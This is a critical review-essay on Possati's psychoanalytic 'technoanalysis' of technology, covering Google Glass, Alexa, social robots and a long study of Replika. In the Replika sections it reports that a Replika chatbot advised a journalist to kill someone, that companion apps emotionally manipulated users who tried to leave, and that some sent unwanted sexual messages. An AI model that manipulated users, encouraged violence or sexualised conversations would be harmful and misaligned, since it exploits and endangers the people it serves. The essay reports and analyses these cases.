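To apply the test to artifacts, Possati describes their effects on people with a notation from postphenomenology, the philosophical study of how technologies shape human experience, associated with Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek. In this notation, H is the human, T the technology and W the world (p. 118). Someone who wears glasses sees the world through them, so the person and the glasses are grouped together: (H-T) → W. A doctor learns about the body by reading a magnetic resonance scan, which is the "hermeneutic" relation: H → (T-W). With a brain implant, person and device merge into a cyborg: (H/T) → W.

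Possati also reverses the relations so that they start from the machine. He describes the Metaverse, Meta's planned virtual world, as T(W) → H, because the technology sets the conditions of a world and people must adapt to it.

Possati describes an anti-mediation as an experience in which people sense how fragile the border between human and nonhuman is, and feel that something inorganic is invading them (pp. 127–128). He relates it to the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people use technology to recover the protection of the womb. In an anti-mediation, they lose that protection. He connects this experience to repression by saying that people perceive it but cannot put the perception into words (p. 129).

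### Google Glass

Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a camera and a display that showed information from the internet. Google withdrew the first version in 2015. Possati lists some ordinary reasons for the failure, including the high price, a four-hour battery, overheating, worries about privacy and the lack of a clear purpose (pp. 120–121). But he thinks the decisive reason was that people found the device uncanny and feared for their eyes and brains. He expresses its structure like this:

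[(H/T) → W] + {[(H-T) → W] + [H → (T-W)]}

The wearer looks through Google Glass and also reads information from it. According to Possati, Google wanted to combine these two relations into a cyborg relation that would change the wearer's identity. The combination failed and produced an anti-mediation. He suggests using different materials, connecting the glasses to other devices or telling a better story about how Google designed them.

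Possati's evidence for the fear is a review of YouTube comments. A note to the chapter names four videos, but he does not say how many comments he read, how he chose them or how many expressed fear. One of the videos is called "What Happened to Google Glass?", so some of the commenters were probably discussing a product they knew had failed. He also does not show that the commenters had worn the glasses. The comments may be evidence that some people disliked the idea of the device, but not that this dislike mattered more than the price or the battery.

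The formula does not help to decide, because Possati does not define the plus signs or say when a combination of relations will succeed. A smartwatch also sits on the body and gives its wearer information to read, and many people wear one without feeling that it threatens their humanity.

### Alexa and the imagined redesign

The method for identifying an anti-mediation starts from a disturbance in people's experience of a technology (pp. 129–130). The technoanalyst assumes the disturbance is an effect of suggestion, then redesigns the artifact to introduce an opposite suggestion. If the disturbance disappears, it was a human projection, and if it persists, it was real.

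Possati's example is the fear that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, steals its users' data (p. 131). He identifies two relations in the existing device. In the first, T(H/W), Alexa is part of the background and connects the home to a worldwide exchange of data. In the second, H → T(W), the user talks to it. He then imagines an Alexa with two different relations. In the hermeneutic relation, H → (T-W), users can read what the machine is doing. In the immersive relation, H ↔ (T/W), users and their technological surroundings act on each other. Users of the new Alexa would have access to more data about the machine and its actions.

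If the fear goes away, Possati concludes that it was "just the effect of a suggestion". If it remains, he concludes that it is an anti-mediation and not the projection of a fantasy.

Neither conclusion follows. Users might stop being afraid because they can now see what Alexa records or prevent it from recording. In that case their fear was justified and the redesign dealt with its cause, but Possati's test would still classify the fear as a projection. Possati himself cites reports that Alexa collected more data than users realised and kept data they thought they had deleted. If the fear remained, users might distrust Amazon, or might have read the new information and found it alarming.

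The comparison with the clinic also fails, because a designer who changes Alexa changes the thing people are afraid of, whereas an analyst who makes a negative suggestion doesn't change the patient's past. A closer equivalent would be to reassure users about an Alexa that had not changed. Researchers could compare them with users whose Alexa really did collect less data, and so begin to separate the effect of the reassurance from the effect of the change. Possati also drops Baldini's caution by treating a vanished fear of Alexa as proof of suggestion, when a vanished improvement in the clinic is considered inconclusive.

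Possati contradicts himself about what it means when a perception survives the test. On page 130 he says that the test can isolate perceptions that do not come from suggestion, but that it cannot show which of them are anti-mediations. On page 131 he treats a fear of data theft that survives the test as an anti-mediation without any further step. That fear is an odd candidate anyway, since people easily put it into words, and Possati cites several articles about it.

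Nobody carried out the redesign. The Alexa case is a thought experiment, and it leaves the test with no results from any artifact.

### Social robots

In *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing*, the philosopher Johanna Seibt and colleagues (2020) argue that people sometimes perceive nonhuman social capacities that a robot really has. They call this sociomorphing. Most research on social robots instead assumes that people treat robots socially because they project human qualities onto them. Seibt and colleagues compare sociomorphing with how people deal with animals. A person can respond to a dog as a social partner without mistaking it for a human being.

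Possati welcomes the distinction but rejects the theory behind it. Seibt describes robots as simulating human actions to different degrees, from full functional replication to mere approximation. Possati objects that this still measures everything social against the human being. He imagines a robot meant to present an architectural project but, because of a bug, able only to jerk its arm into the air (pp. 136–137). One visitor takes this for a Nazi salute and another for a call for help, while the designers see a fault. Possati asks what the robot is simulating, and proposes studying how people and robots negotiate the meaning of what happens.

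The example shows that people interpret the same movement differently, but Seibt can accept that. She defines a simulation as a similar, simpler process with sufficiently similar effects, so whether something counts as a simulation does not depend on what any one visitor thinks. Possati has a better point about groups. In *Sociomorphing and an Actor-Network approach to Social Robotics*, Bisconti and Possati describe a nursing home where two people talk about a robot or cuddle it together. The robot affects how the two people relate to each other, which an experiment with one person and one robot would miss.

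Possati wants to use the negative-suggestion test to tell when people are projecting and when they are perceiving something real (pp. 140–141). The technoanalyst changes the robot or its setting, then introduces an opposite relation, from machine to human. Whatever the second change cancels was the observer's own projection. The technoanalyst then repeats the procedure for the projections of the people who interact with the robot. Possati regards what remains after both rounds as genuine sociomorphing. He later adds that the analyst must also remove suggestion that passes from robots to people.

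He does not say what the opposite relation would be for any actual robot. Changing the robot's design would also bring back the problem with Alexa. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes a robot's human-like design from its users' perception of it as human-like, and warns that without this distinction it is unclear which to change. A redesign can change both at once, so the technoanalyst would not know whether a reaction disappeared because people stopped projecting or because the robot no longer did what they had correctly perceived.

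Possati admits that the method needs future experiments, but says that existing studies confirm its "consistency and usefulness" (p. 142). None of the studies he describes used the method. In one, Sofia Serholt (2018) observed children with a robotic tutor in a Swedish school and found that the interaction broke down when the robot lacked the humanlike understanding they expected, which is evidence of projection and of what happens when it fails. In another, Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to switch off a robot, which in some cases objected. The objection made people more likely to leave the robot on, although most still switched it off. They hesitated longest when an objecting robot had previously behaved like a machine. Possati thinks such reactions show that people unconsciously perceive something nonhuman, but they may equally have heard the objection as a human plea.

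Another difficulty is that the test is meant to separate anthropomorphizing from sociomorphing, which Bisconti and Possati call "never separable" because both are abstract aspects of the same changing network. In the book, Possati also says that both emerge from negotiation between people and robots (p. 144). He could still ask how much each contributes to a particular encounter, but the test does not measure that, because it only sorts reactions into those that survive and those that vanish.

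## The Replika case, rival approaches and the book's reception

Possati's longest study of an AI system, in chapter 4, is of Replika, a chatbot from the San Francisco company Luka that acts as a friend, partner or mentor and adapts to each user. Possati puts its users at about seven million (p. 152). He interprets the story of how Replika was created and does not use the negative-suggestion test.

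Possati begins with a September 2020 article in the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. A journalist told Replika that somebody hated AI and asked for advice. Replika recommended eliminating the person and confirmed that this meant killing. Possati asks why a program built to help people was so indifferent to death. He looks for the cause in what the designers passed on to the machine, which he places somewhere between two other possible explanations, the training data and software too crude to filter them.

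Possati borrows the concept of habitus from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to explain how designers could pass anything on to a machine. A habitus is the set of dispositions that people absorb from their social surroundings, mostly without noticing and, Bourdieu thought, through the body. Possati argues that a machine acquires a habitus through its design (p. 160).

### From a friend's death to an app

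Eugenia Kuyda founded Luka with Philip Dudchuk in 2013, according to Pediconi (2025). At the end of 2015, a car killed her closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, in Moscow. Kuyda gathered thousands of his messages and built a chatbot that imitated him. Strangers who tried it confided in it, which gave her the idea for Replika, a chatbot that would grow with its user instead of imitating someone who had died.

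Possati takes this story from magazine articles, mainly a feature in *The Verge*, and from a video in which Kuyda tells it. He also talked with Replika and noticed clichés, contradictions and sudden changes of subject, along with some inventive storytelling. He reports no interviews with Kuyda or her colleagues.

Possati interprets the story through Freud's account of mourning. The mourner knows that the loved person is gone, but withdraws the attachment slowly, one memory at a time, and only then is free to form new ones. Sometimes the mourner resists this so strongly that they turn away from reality and hallucinate the lost person. Possati thinks something similar happened at Luka, where Kuyda put her attachment into software that reproduced her friend, so that her mourning never ended and now repeats itself in the app. "The unreinvested libido has been transformed into an algorithm," he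 writes (pp. 166–167). Following the cultural theorist Mark Fisher, he calls this a "de-humanization" of the unconscious, because the drives go on acting outside the person who had them. He sees traces of the mourning in Replika's avatar, which wears black, stands alone in a white room and hardly moves (p. 169).

Possati's own quotations count against this reading. On page 163 he quotes a report that Kuyda had begun to feel at peace about Mazurenko's death, partly because the chatbot gave her somewhere to direct her grief. That sounds more like mourning coming to an end. The chatbot imitating Mazurenko fits the description of a replica of the lost person, but Replika fits it less well, since it takes on whatever role a stranger gives it. Kuyda's work on Replika could equally be the new attachment that Freud expected a recovering mourner to form.

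It is also unclear why unfinished mourning would produce a chatbot that recommends murder. Someone who cannot accept a death might just as well build a machine that is terrified of death, and Possati could have traced that to mourning too. He offers a simpler explanation himself on page 168, that the algorithm cannot understand the human world because it is only a set of computations. If that is right, Replika would have given the same advice if Mazurenko had lived.

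Possati calls his hypothesis "entirely plausible" and says that many studies of algorithms confirm it (p. 167). The studies he cites show that programmers' choices, institutions and users shape what algorithms do, but not that a founder's grief can shape them.

Interviews with Luka's designers could have helped. They might have explained why the avatar wears black, though a Freudian would not accept their reasons as the whole story. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026), in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, also study mourning through chatbots, and they combine press reports about people who use digital recreations of the dead with interviews of potential users. A comparison with Marfa, another Luka chatbot, would have helped more. Pediconi notes that users could talk to Marfa about their "hopes and fears". If Marfa had also approved of murder, Mazurenko's death would look less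 important.

Possati admits that he needed users' conversations and the source code to verify his claims properly, and says that company restrictions kept him from getting them (p. 175). He could still have put the journalist's questions to other companies' chatbots.

### The removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". In a statement quoted in the blog post *replika your money or your wife* (2023), Kuyda told users on 12 February that the filters were "here to stay". But in late March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

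The update was close to the kind of redesign that technoanalysis calls for, though nobody planned it as an experiment. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied its effects in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Users wrote about 23 negative posts a day before the change and about 141 afterwards. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in February 2022 or after a different Replika update. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the companion.

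Active Reddit users are probably more attached to Replika than most people who download it. The dates are also uncertain because, according to the blog post, Luka had begun to filter conversations in January. If so, the filters had already affected some of the people who wrote the "before" posts, and the real change may have been larger.

The posts support Possati's general view that people invest feelings in Replika that they would otherwise invest in a person, and that a change in design can badly disturb those feelings. The posts also show a great deal of mourning, but the users were mourning their own companions, which does not show that Kuyda's grief for Mazurenko shaped the software.

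Nobody built ChatGPT to bring back a dead friend, but De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that ChatGPT users also reacted with sadness and longing when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, though less strongly than Replika's users had. He explains both reactions with attachment theory, which holds that people under stress seek out figures who make them feel safe. An AI companion is always available, responds to its user and rarely judges, so users become strongly attached to it. On this account, Replika's users grieved more because Luka had designed it for relationships, regardless of the death that led to the project.

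The profit motive can explain some behaviour that might otherwise look like a designer's unconscious wish. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One companion responded, "I exist solely for you, remember?" A follower of Possati could interpret this as a mourner's refusal to let go, but companies that earn more when users stay have an obvious reason to make leaving hard, whether or not anyone there is in mourning.

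Similar incentives may explain Replika's sexual behaviour. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints, describes people who wanted support or therapeutic conversation and received sexual messages and pictures instead. Some accused Luka of using sex to sell subscriptions. This does not prove Luka's intent, but romantic relationships were one of the paid features. Possati writes about capitalism at length in this chapter but does not discuss how Replika makes money.

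### An experiment closer to the test

De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing suggestion than anything in Possati's book. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that either turned the companion cold or left it the same. They told half the participants that they could return to the original companion, then measured how much each participant would mourn.

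| Imagined update | Mourning without the option to return | Mourning with the option |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| The companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The offer to restore the original companion roughly doubled people's mourning when the update had changed nothing. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the offer made people wonder whether the update had secretly changed their companion. If they are right, suggestion caused the increase.

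When the companion had turned cold, the offer reduced the mourning but did not remove it. Possati's test does not clearly classify a partial reduction. As with Alexa, it would also be wrong to call the mourning that vanished a projection, since users in the scenario had really lost something and could now have it back.

In another experiment, participants imagined an apparent improvement to their companion, which could now talk with thousands more people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. They reported more mourning (40) than people whose companion had only become better with language (21) or had not changed (14). De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people mourn when they feel the original companion is gone, even if the technology has become more capable. This finding fits Possati's emphasis on relations between people and machines, but explaining it doesn't require an unconscious.

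It is also unclear whether Replika's users experienced an anti-mediation. They wrote of "heartbreak" and "sexual rejection", so they wanted the machine closer and did not feel invaded by it. Their experience better fits the loss of a promised protection, which Possati also associates with anti-mediation.

Designers can use these findings whichever theory is right. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes research by Rocha, who read several years of discussions among Replika users and found them advising each other on how to guide a companion through a system update. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, argue that companies should plan how such relationships end, and report that no platform has deliberately done so.

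### Responsibility towards users

Possati draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh to reach an ethical conclusion about the Replika case. Discussions of responsibility usually focus on agents, the people who act, but Coeckelbergh also considers "patients", the people an action affects. An agent needs to understand an AI system partly because patients may demand reasons for what the system did to them.

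Possati goes further and writes that an agent cannot act ethically until it meets the patient's request, regardless of moral principles (p. 174). This is too strong, because Luka could not do what everyone asked. Some Replika users wanted erotic role-play back, others wanted the sexual messages to stop, and the Garante wanted to protect children. The journalist's Replika had also complied with a request too readily. Coeckelbergh's more modest demand for reasons works better here, since Luka left its users unsure why their companions had changed and how long the change would last.

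The Garante later fined Luka €5 million. According to its press release, *AI: The Italian Data Protection Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"* (2025), as of early February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data. Its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not check users' ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks it had since introduced were still deficient. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. An appeal against the decision was pending in May 2025.

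The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision lists infringements of the rules on telling people how their data is used. To that extent, the law matches Coeckelbergh and Possati's view that a company must answer to the people its system affects. But the Garante held Luka responsible, whereas Possati includes software among the responsible agents (p. 174). The Garante also found the infringements without using any theory of the designers' unconscious.

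### Turkle, the Lacanians and Johanssen

Possati claims that his method sets the book apart from earlier work on psychoanalysis and digital technology (pp. 25–28). The Replika chapter is a good test of this claim because it discusses an actual AI system.

Possati credits Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, as the first to recognise that psychoanalysis matters for the study of AI. From *The Second Self* (1984) to *Alone Together* (2011), she used observation and dozens of interviews to investigate how computers change the people who use them. In *Alone Together* she argues that constant connection has spread a new kind of loneliness. He objects that she uses psychoanalytic concepts only occasionally, makes people seem too passive and is too pessimistic. He also thinks she blames machines for mental conflicts, when a machine can itself result from such a conflict.

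Recent evidence supports part of Possati's complaint about pessimism. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. Turkle could answer that the relief did not build up from one session to the next, and that in another study daily texting with a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. She could also cite her interviews, whereas Possati learned about Replika's makers from journalists and about its users from Facebook groups.

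Isabel Millar's *The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a Lacanian study of what AI means for people as speaking and sexed beings. She is interested in enjoyment, sex robots and how films portray artificial women. She uses Lacan's term "lathouse" for the gadgets that science produces and that stir desire. Possati, who now rejects Lacan, complains that Millar concentrates too much on sex, does not discuss how psychoanalysis can justify its claims and offers no new method.

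Millar could reply that Replika proves her right about sex. De Freitas and colleagues report that roughly half of its users are in a romantic relationship with their companion, and the worst crisis among its users began when Luka removed erotic role-play. Possati mentions that Replika can become a boyfriend or girlfriend but interprets the app almost entirely through death, which is surprising for someone who wants to return to Freud. He also relies on the theory he rejects when he explains Replika's bug with Lacan's distinction between the real and the symbolic (p. 168).

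André Nusselder, another Lacanian, argues in *Interface Fantasy* (2009) that the computer screen works as a screen of fantasy. For Lacan, people never have direct access to the real, and fantasy connects it with the images and symbols they live among; Nusselder thinks computer interfaces do the same. Possati finds the thesis interesting but calls it a metaphor without a methodological foundation. Nusselder could answer that he never promised a general method for studying AI, as Possati acknowledges. Possati also gives no more foundation for his own comparison when he writes that Replika's algorithm "plays the role of a dream" (p. 167).

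Possati considers Jacob Johanssen's *Psychoanalysis and Digital Culture* (2019) closest to his own work. Johanssen uses Freud and the French analyst Didier Anzieu to study empirically how people engage with media, both consciously and unconsciously. Possati objects that Johanssen treats psychoanalysis as a theory of culture or an art of interpretation rather than as a science. But on page 161 Possati says that understanding Replika requires "a narrative, an interpretation, and a theory". He then interprets a narrative and runs no experiment, so Johanssen could fairly ask what makes the chapter more scientific than Johanssen's own research.

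Johanssen has since developed a Lacanian account of chatbots. In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) argue that ChatGPT can embody what Lacan called the big Other, the authority that people imagine behind language and social rules. Users can type any question into its blank page and always get an answer, so they can imagine that it knows everything. Its mistakes do not undermine the comparison, because Lacan's Other is also incomplete. Black and Johanssen are more interested in what this relationship reveals about people's desires than in whether the chatbot has desires.

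### Reception

The book has received limited scholarly attention, and no full review seems to have appeared by December 2026. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, the philosopher Jos de Mul calls the return to Freud's view of psychoanalysis as a natural science "an original move" and praises the use of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's biosemiotics to connect psychoanalysis with AI. An endorsement of Possati's 2021 book praised him for combining Latour with Lacan, whom he has now abandoned.

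A bookseller's page for Possati's book has a longer version of de Mul's text and credits it to an anonymous review. In a passage missing from the publisher's version, the reviewer expects criticism from people who think psychoanalysis is outmoded, and from Lacanians and others who see psychoanalysis as an art of interpretation.

Cheong (2024) reviewed the 2021 book in *AI & Society*. The three-page review cites Frederick Crews's *Freud: The Making of an Illusion*, a very hostile biography. The review covers the earlier theory, so it can't be used to judge whether technoanalysis works.

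The Replika study has probably reached more readers as an article than as a chapter. The first version, *Psychoanalyzing artificial intelligence* (Possati, 2022), appeared in *AI & Society* and has 32 citations in the Scinapse index. The printed issue and the book both date from 2023, so "Possati 2023" may mean either. Pediconi cites one of them for the story of Mazurenko's death, so it is hard to tell from the citation whether she accepts the theory.

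Black and Johanssen cite both of Possati's books among works that ask what AI reveals about being human. They instead criticize scholars who drew on Possati's algorithmic unconscious, including Heimann and Hübener, for treating AI as a psychoanalytic subject. They argue that a chatbot was never a child, never had to find its place in language and society, and never repressed a trauma. Possati could agree that a chatbot has no individual unconscious. He would find it harder to defend his claim that a designer's drives become "autonomous and active" in software (p. 169), since a drive needs a body.

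Other philosophers have used Replika to reach more sceptical conclusions. In *Spinoza, Freud et l'intelligence artificielle*, Ledoux-Sgambato draws on both thinkers to reject the comparison between AI and human thought, and examines the consequences of simulating emotional relationships. Monti and colleagues (2026) ask what is essentially human in talking to Replika, and whether it misleads people into expecting care from something that cannot care. They note that people apply social rules to technology even when they know it isn't human. This habit would explain much of what Possati attributes to unconscious identification.

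Possati continued the project as editor of *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a collection of essays on psychoanalysis and the problem of control. It begins with Paul Jorion's proposal for a Freudian model of the human subject that programmers could implement. *On the algorithmic unconscious*, a discussion of the volume, calls Possati a pioneer in applying psychoanalysis to AI.
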